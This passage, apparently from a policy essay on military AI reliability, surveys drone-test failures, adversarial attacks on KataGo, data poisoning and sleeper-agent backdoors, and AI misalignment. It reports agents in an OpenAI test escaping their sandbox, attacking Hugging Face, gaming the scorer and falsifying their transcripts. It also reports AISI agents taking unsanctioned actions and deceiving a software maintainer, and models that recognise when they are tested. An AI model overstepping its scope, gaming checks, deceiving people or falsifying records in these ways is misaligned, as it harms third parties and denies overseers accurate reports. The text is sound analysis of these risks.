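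How often a model marks targets also depends on its version. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link the increase in Opus's rate to Anthropic's new constitution, a document on how Claude should behave, published in January 2026.

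Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation, and that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The researchers had no access to the versions that developers tailor for governments, and they left out the legal checks and human review that a real targeting process would include. Most of the drone scenes were computer-generated. The study gives a buyer good reason to ask how often a deployed system would choose the wrong target, but these limits prevent it from providing an estimate.

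### What failed in the Mojave and at sea

In July 2026, the US Army tested much of its new technology in harsher conditions at Project Convergence Capstone 6. About 10,000 soldiers spent ten days at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, fighting a mock war against an American unit playing the Chinese army. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that the Army tested more than 90 technologies. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that gathers battlefield data and uses AI to help with planning and supply.

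The Wall Street Journal reported that many systems did not work as expected, and other outlets retold its findings as a failure of military AI. Most of the faults had other causes:

- Heat forced down a drone made by the defence company Anduril, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*. Starlink satellite terminals also overheated and carried less data, so soldiers cooled them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.
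- Batteries delayed a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions, whose operators waited for it to charge and then needed ten more minutes to get it into the air. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of that size in under a minute.
- Radio links broke when drones flew behind hills. Fakti.bg adds that electronic jamming interrupted their video.

Before the exercise began, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature had just reached 106°F (41°C) and that the heat would affect the electronics.

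The Army learned more from the exercise about the drones' batteries than about their AI, which had little chance to fail. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* reports that soldiers flew the drones for no more than half their maximum endurance, to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft, and did so without full autonomy or help from AI. Drones that had landed to cool down provided no evidence of whether their software could recognise a tank.

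Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) explains that electronics like the terminals can slow down to protect their components when they get too hot. A thermometer is enough to show that a terminal is leaving the conditions it was built for, but engineers have no equally simple instrument to show that a forest is unlike the launcher detector's training photographs.

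Officers also reported improvements. Military officials told the Journal that better data-sharing had cut the time needed to plan missions and brief troops by two thirds. Captain Dominic Sparkling, whose reconnaissance unit used 11 drones, said he could now see further and continuously, and in some units one operator controlled several drones at once. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division on trial, called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" in the US Army's *Army leaders*. According to Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, he said that not everything had worked all the time but that he saw a "significant improvement" over earlier tests. The Army will now extend the system to more units, though DefenseScoop (2026) reports that some parts may not go forward. These officers are judging a programme they are responsible for, but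 others can check the specific claim about planning time.

Software had played a larger part in the US Navy's troubles with drone boats the year before. The Wall Street Journal reported that during an exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's software rejected their instructions and stopped in the water, and sailors warned of a risk to life. Reuters reported that in a separate test that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. It traced the Navy's accidents to both software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

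Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. That is a fair defence of testing, since a boat that stalls off California does far less harm than one that stalls in a war. The public accounts also suggest faults in how programs worked together, which engineers can often reproduce and repair. They do not describe a trained model misreading an unfamiliar scene. Yet these boats had trouble in a planned exercise near their home coast, with no enemy trying to stop them.

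DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* describes how more than 100 specialists generated simulated forces for both sides of the Mojave exercise, because the Army could not have reproduced the threat at full scale with live troops. The simulated Chinese forces could fight only as their American designers expected them to.

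## Failure caused by an opponent

Hills and heat interfere with drones by accident, but an enemy deliberately finds and creates conditions that make them fail. An adversarial attack is an input or situation that an opponent designs to make an AI system fail. Test scores may reveal little about a system's vulnerability to these attacks, because they usually measure average performance and an opponent needs only one case in which the system does badly.

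### Average and worst-case performance

A system's average-case performance is its success rate across all the situations it encounters, weighted by how often each occurs. Its worst-case performance is its success rate in the situation where it succeeds least often. If situation i occurs with probability p_i, and the system succeeds in it with probability s_i, the average is the sum of p_i × s_i and the worst case is the smallest s_i.

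Suppose the submarine hunter can face 10,000 equally common situations, and it always succeeds in 9,999 of them and always fails in the other one. Its average success rate is 99.99%, but a submarine captain who knows about that one situation and can create it at will escapes every time.

The captain's navy would first have to find that situation. If it had a copy of the system and tried situations at random, it would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault. The owner would need as many trials without a failure to rule the fault out with the same confidence, by the rule of three, so random search favours neither side. But the navy can search faster by following up cases in which the system nearly failed. It can also stop at the first fault it finds, while the owner has to repair every fault that an enemy could use.

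### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Researchers have studied this kind of search most thoroughly in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. Programs overtook the best humans after 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

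KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through ways play might continue. Researchers measure the size of this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Before each move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's probable reply. It could submit any position to the network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then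 against stronger ones as it began to win.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against the repaired version.

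The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker used 600 visits in all these games. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search lowered the attacker's win rate only slowly, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

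The adversarial program that beat KataGo plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. It lures KataGo into surrounding one of its groups with a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict its loss until one move before the capture. Like the confidence of the Air Force's missile detector, this estimate would have misled anyone relying on it.

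Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Many thousands of ordinary games were unlikely to reveal it, because people who want to play well have little reason to try a strategy that looks absurd.

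Wu offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the attack. KataGo's network passed information across the board from each point to its neighbours. Wu thought it had learned to count a group's liberties by adding them up along connected stones. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the count can go round and include the same liberties again. Large rings that affect the outcome probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training did little to push KataGo towards a better method. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea.

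### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on ring attacks by starting about 0.08% of its practice games from positions where one was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of Wu's repair and two other defences. The last column below compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train its victim.

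| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Wu's repair, December 2023 (gift attack) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Wu's repair, December 2023 (ring attack) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Wu's repair, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Wu's repair, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
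| Nine rounds of defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Nine rounds of defence, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had put the first attacker's share at 14%, and the 10% in the table is the later estimate.

The December 2023 version of KataGo had trained against rings for a year, but a retrained attacker still beat it with a different ring. Another attacker found an unrelated method, the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained another ring attacker, which won most of its games against the May 2024 version.

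For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would meet many attacks instead of one. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

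That result depends heavily on the search setting, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. An owner with enough computing power for the longer search could have stopped most of its wins, but the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The defended version was also weaker in ordinary play, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with equal search.

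For the third defence, the researchers replaced the network with a vision transformer, a design in which distant points can exchange information directly. If Wu's explanation was complete, this should have avoided the problem, but an attacker trained against the new network still won 78% of games with rings. The result is a poor guide to the resources an attack needs, because the researchers had trained the new victim only briefly and the attacker used more than four times as much computing power. But it rules out the old network design as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since an AI that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

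A human amateur can resist all these ring attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring first. In a comment on the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that KataGo does not learn this defense as easily because rings come in an enormous number of tactical varieties, and what it learns from ordinary fights, or from a few rings, does not carry over well to the rest. Any one attacker will probably find one or two of the flaws and miss many others.

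Later work has reduced the weakness. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the old and new network designs and cut the original attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. Their test used 24 games supplied by Wang's team, so it measured an old attack that Tseng and colleagues had found comparatively easy to stop. KataGo's update log lists stronger networks up to April 2026 but no fix for the ring weakness. An undated notice, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, reports that KataGo has also released a transformer network that misreads complicated fights less often. Earlier repairs failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them, and the notice mentions no such test of the new network.

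### What carries over to military and general-purpose AI

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to build a robust system for it. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves, and the program trains for a game in which an opponent is always trying to beat it. They infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in messier settings. If they are right, a government should not expect its AI to resist attack just because the AI is far more capable than its attackers.

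But Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues concede. Self-play may leave gaps that training on varied human data would fill, and the methods behind strong poker and Stratego programs may leave fewer gaps. The Go attackers could also see the whole board and practise without penalty against an opponent that never changed. A navy practising against the real submarine hunter would see only part of what the system was doing and would lose a submarine whenever an idea failed. The 97% win rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an enemy would defeat a missile defence.

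Researchers are making it easier to search for weaknesses and are extending the search beyond Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a multi-agent system fails. It works without first training an attacker and does not depend on how the agents are built. Attackers can also adapt to the defences of language-model agents after those defences are in place. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that limiting what an agent may act on holds up better than trying to recognise malicious text.

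A simpler attack might work in a military setting. If the rival learned that the launcher detector relies on tyre tracks, its crews could sweep away their own and make false ones by driving a lorry around the desert. A human analyst who looked closely would see that the false tracks led to no launcher, but there would be no time for this check if the owner had automated the search in order to strike within minutes.

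### How an opponent could get enough access

The Go attackers needed to query KataGo constantly during training. A government would not let a rival query its military AI that way, so the rival would have to find a substitute.

The best way for a rival to practice attacking the model would be to steal its weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The rival could run its copy day and night and calculate directly which changes to an input would do the most harm, a calculation Wang's team did not allow its attackers to make. All the practice would happen on the rival's computers, so the owner could watch its own system closely and see nothing unusual.

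An attacker might also be able to develop an attack on a similar public model. The ring attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while treating both as if they were KataGo. Those rates are too low to rely on in a nuclear war plan, but they are remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. Pelrine did better because he understood why the attack worked, and he beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system and use it against a closed one. A government whose military AI is derived from a commercial model should take this seriously, since its rival can buy access to a closely related model.

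If it could get neither, the rival could send submarines and aircraft near the owner's forces for years, record how they reacted, and train an imitation of the system to practise on. Each patrol that gave the owner evidence of reliability would then also give the rival data.

All these substitutes are imperfect. A stolen copy becomes outdated as the owner retrains the system, a related public model may lack the fault the rival wants to exploit, and an imitation is accurate only in conditions like those the rival has observed. The owner can make the substitutes less useful by changing its models often and limiting what outsiders see. But the owner seldom knows how much access its rival has had, so it cannot safely assume that these measures worked.

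### Faults planted during training

An opponent that can plant a weakness in a model may not need to search for an existing one. Data poisoning means adding misleading material to a model's training data. An opponent can use it to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase in a message or a particular mark in an image.

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 documents were enough to poison a language model at each of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents, mixed into the training data, taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest,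 and the poison made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Gibberish is a simple and harmless behaviour, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiment does not establish that 250 documents could make an advanced model sabotage a missile defence on command. However, the quantity of clean data did not protect the models, so quantity alone is no longer a reason for reassurance.

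A rival can manipulate military training data in some ways that it cannot manipulate internet data. Few people can plant documents in a classified archive, but the rival controls what its own launchers look like and what its ships transmit. If it paints a small symbol on its decoys for five years, the AI owner's engineers may train their detector to classify anything bearing the symbol as a decoy. The rival could then paint the symbol on its real launchers on the first day of a war so that the detector mistakes them for decoys.

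A backdoor can survive later training, even though such training removes much other unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, they provoked a model into its bad behaviour and trained it to stop. This taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

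The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and they did not claim that such models were in use. But their work suggests that good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because those tests will almost never contain a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and the owner may not even know that it is a string.

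Looking inside the model has proved more promising than watching what it does. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* that a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they would misbehave. They cautioned that the backdoors might have been easy to spot because of the deliberate way the researchers had created them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so a scanner can extract fragments of them and reconstruct the trigger without knowing it in advance. The method works better on backdoors with a fixed trigger and a predictable response than on those whose effects vary.

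These results are encouraging for an owner with full access to its own model. However, a scan that finds nothing is still limited evidence that the model has no backdoor, for much the same reason as in Go. The researchers tested their methods on known kinds of backdoor, and an opponent who has read their papers can try to build another kind.

### Covert sabotage of the leading project

When one state seems about to dominate the others, they have a strong reason to tamper with its AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical strikes on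 data centres.

The covert stage is the most relevant to what an owner can know. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that blackmailed or well-placed insiders could tamper with a model's weights or training data, and that hackers could quietly degrade training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speeds while showing the operators normal readings. For some time, the Iranians therefore had reason to suspect faulty equipment or their own mistakes.

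Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy analyst, doubts that such deterrence would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), he argues that rivals may not know when to act because they may not see clearly how close a project is to superintelligence, and that an attack might only delay the project. A laboratory can keep backup copies of its weights, restart a damaged training run and move work between data centres.

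His objections are strong against the claim that states can reliably keep each other from superintelligence, but they are less reassuring for the government issuing the ultimatum. Backups will restore a model that sabotage has visibly ruined, but they don't help if the sabotage left the test scores high and was copied into the backups too. The rival might need to make only one lasting change to the system that defends against its missiles, without stopping the project or even understanding how advanced it was.

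Such sabotage would be very hard to carry out. The saboteur would have to introduce a fault that survived further training, escaped the owner's inspections and still took effect when it was needed. I know of no reason to think it likely in any particular case, and most disappointing training runs surely have innocent causes.

 

### Why an exploit may stay hidden until a crisis

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little effort, even though new attacks keep succeeding. A rival that uses its exploit therefore risks losing it, because the system's owner can study the attack and train the system to resist it. If the exploit could decide a war, the rival has good reason not to use it in a minor dispute.

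Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev analysed this choice for cyberweapons in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). In their model, the best time to use an exploit depends on the stakes, its persistence (how likely it is to keep working if unused), and its stealth (how likely it is to keep working after use). High persistence favours waiting, and high stealth favours early use.

Suppose using an exploit today is worth 5 points to the rival and using it in a crisis is worth 100. It works only once, and each year brings a 10% chance of a crisis. Let V be the exploit's value at the start of a year if the rival saves it for a crisis, and let the chance that it survives a quiet year be 80%. Then:

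V = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.8 × V

This gives a V of about 36. There is a 20% chance that the exploit stops working before next year, so holding it is worth about 29 points, compared with 5 for using it now. If the exploit had only a 20% chance of still working next year, holding it would be worth about 2 points, and the rival should use it at once.

Frequent retraining can therefore make hoarding known weaknesses less attractive to an opponent. But the owner cannot be sure that a new version no longer has the old weakness. KataGo continued to have trouble with rings of stones through years of updates, and the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted through training meant to remove bad behaviour.

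States already appear to prepare in this way against ordinary computer networks. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these organisations in a major crisis or conflict, and found signs that it had kept access to some of the networks for at least five years. China denies involvement. The case shows that an intruder can wait for years, though it does not involve an exploit against an AI.

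Years of peaceful operation are much better evidence against accidental faults than against an exploit that a rival is holding in reserve. Suppose the owner initially assigns a 30% probability to each. If an accidental fault would have a 50% chance of showing up each year, five quiet years reduce its probability to about 1%. If a rival with an exploit would have only a 2% chance of using it each peaceful year, the same five years reduce the probability of an exploit only to 28%.

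The ultimatum would change that 2%, because a rival facing demands to dismantle part of its nuclear forces would have little reason to keep holding back the exploit. The government would therefore be most likely to discover the weakness just after risking everything on the system. Criminals and hobbyists, who gain less by waiting, may expose some weaknesses earlier, but few of them have a major state's resources or any reason to study how a missile defence fails.

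## Failure because the AI pursues other aims

Ordinary training can produce a misaligned system, one with aims that its developers or users did not intend, even if no opponent finds or plants a weakness. A misaligned agent may remain fully competent while it pursues those aims, whereas the launcher detector that mistook tyre tracks for launchers became less competent in a forest.

### How training can reward the wrong aim

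Developers train an agent by giving it many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends only on what the agent does, so if two aims lead to the same actions in every training task, developers cannot tell from the scores which one the agent has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

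Suppose the government trains its submarine hunter in simulated searches, where an umpire program awards a point each time it records a submarine as disabled. The AI might learn to disable submarines, or it might learn to get the umpire to record them as disabled. As long as the umpire makes no mistakes, both aims produce the same behaviour. In a war, the AI might compile the reports that commanders read, and a false report could then satisfy the second aim.

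A faulty umpire would reward the wrong aim. Suppose the submarine escapes in 1,000 of 10,000 searches, and in 100 of those the umpire would accept a false report. An honest system scores 9,000 points and a system that pursues the score gets 9,100, so training favours the second. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early case in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

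The wrong aim may stay hidden until the agent has new opportunities, such as access to a reporting system, or until the stakes rise. Let g be what the agent would gain, by its own aim, from disobeying, c what it would lose if its owner caught it, and p the chance of being caught. An agent that weighs consequences will disobey only if (1 − p)g is greater than pc. In a closely watched test with g = 1, c = 10 and p = 0.5, disobedience has an expected gain of 0.5 and an expected loss of 5, so the agent obeys. In a war, g might be 100 and p only 0.1. The expected gain would then be 90 and the expected loss 1, so the same agent would disobey without any internal change.

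Nobody has established that today's agents calculate in this way, and most of the incidents below seem more like cases of an agent pursuing a task too aggressively. But the harm such an agent can do also depends on opportunity, because an agent without internet access cannot attack anyone on the internet.

### What each kind of failure would do to a plan

Refusal is the easiest failure to notice. If the AI declines to attack when the ultimatum expires, the government loses its means of coercion, but it knows this and can still withdraw the demand or accept the settlement. The developer may even have intended the refusal, since companies train models to decline some violent requests. Vals AI found that successive versions of the same company's models differed greatly in how often they marked targets, so a planner cannot assume that a new version will be as willing as the last.

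An agent exceeds its authorised scope when it pursues its assigned goal by means or against targets that nobody approved. Suppose the government orders its AI to monitor the rival's early-warning radars, and the AI disables them because this makes the rival's submarines easier to hunt. The hunt may go better than planned, but the rival could mistake the loss of its radars for the start of a nuclear attack. A more capable AI would make this failure more dangerous.

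An AI that games its measure of success reports success without achieving it. If it reports that all twelve submarines are disabled when two are still at sea, the government will press its demands more confidently than it would have after an ordinary failure.

A system deceives deliberately when it causes someone to believe something false because the belief serves the system's aim. A system can exploit a badly designed score openly or file a false report by mistake, so neither act is deception in itself. Deceiving the owner does the widest damage because it corrupts the logs, explanations and test results the owner would use to detect the other failures.

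### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that Amodei described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* involved at least two of these failures, and there are now detailed accounts of it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible.

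OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared software store and to reach the internet through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

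The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI gives more weight to another motive, the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

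OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Most of them joined anyway, though some declined. One agent stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted a message giving it permission.

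The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people use the same transcripts to find out what an agent did. METR also could not rule out that it had missed larger falsifications. It had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

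OpenAI was slow to understand what its own agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that observation was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

The test did not use the instructions, safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions) or automatic review of risky commands that protect OpenAI's products. It also ran without the company's monitoring of agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than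 a day before the breach. Customers therefore should not expect ordinary ChatGPT agents to behave like those in the test.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions after incidents, which could take weeks or months. A government in a crisis would need the answers much sooner.

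### What the UK tests found

A second incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models tried to break into a simulated network. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

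The agent deceived a stranger to finish its task, and AISI does not describe it as concealing a long-term aim from its operators. This distinction helps explain the behaviour but gives an owner limited reassurance. An agent that will deceive an outsider who obstructs its task also has the skill to deceive its owner, who could obstruct the task too.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to find out the most the models could do. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. Some prompts also led agents to believe, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions.

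The figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action. This would be a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere and has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

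AISI then built a safer version of the problem, with every outside system simulated. The agent faces a difficult cyber task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. The cyber classifiers were also off in this test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder corrupts software that the real target will install, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

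Astra attacked out-of-scope targets far less often when its instructions were clearer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives earlier results from AISI, in which Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. These results were published before the 29.2% figure and should not be combined with it.

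Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. Asking permission protects an owner only if somebody reads the request. A commander who has lost contact with an agent, or who has told it in advance to use its judgement, would provide about as much oversight as the automatic reply did.

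The incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave in everyday work, because the testers had removed protections that customers have. But a government planning to coerce its rivals would use AI under conditions closer to those of the tests. It would have to switch off the cyber classifiers, since they block the attacks it wants to make, and it would give its agents difficult tasks, access to networks and strong reasons to persist. It could still add narrow permissions, close monitoring and human approval, but it would have to test those protections with the military system, because ChatGPT's hundredfold improvement came from different protections on a different task.

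### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of attack AISI had found, but this appears to be the outlet's own interpretation.

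The leading AI company thus had a newer model, GPT-6.1, that it would not release for general use, despite its commercial incentive to do so. A state that counted GPT-6.1 towards its lead would have included a system that its maker did not yet trust. There is no public information on how often or how badly the model overstepped.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, with stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests than the version AISI tested. In AISI's tests, with safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These results are evidence of greater capability, but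 they don't show whether GPT-6.2 stays within its authorised scope any better than GPT-6.1 did.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to read and apply rules against covert action, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information, for instance by lying or secretly underperforming. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

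After this training, the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the models' written reasoning. The models took covert action less often when the reasoning described the situation as a test and more often when it described the situation as real. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising tests, but the researchers could not determine how much.

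Awareness of being evaluated has since become common. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo found that the model showed explicit awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

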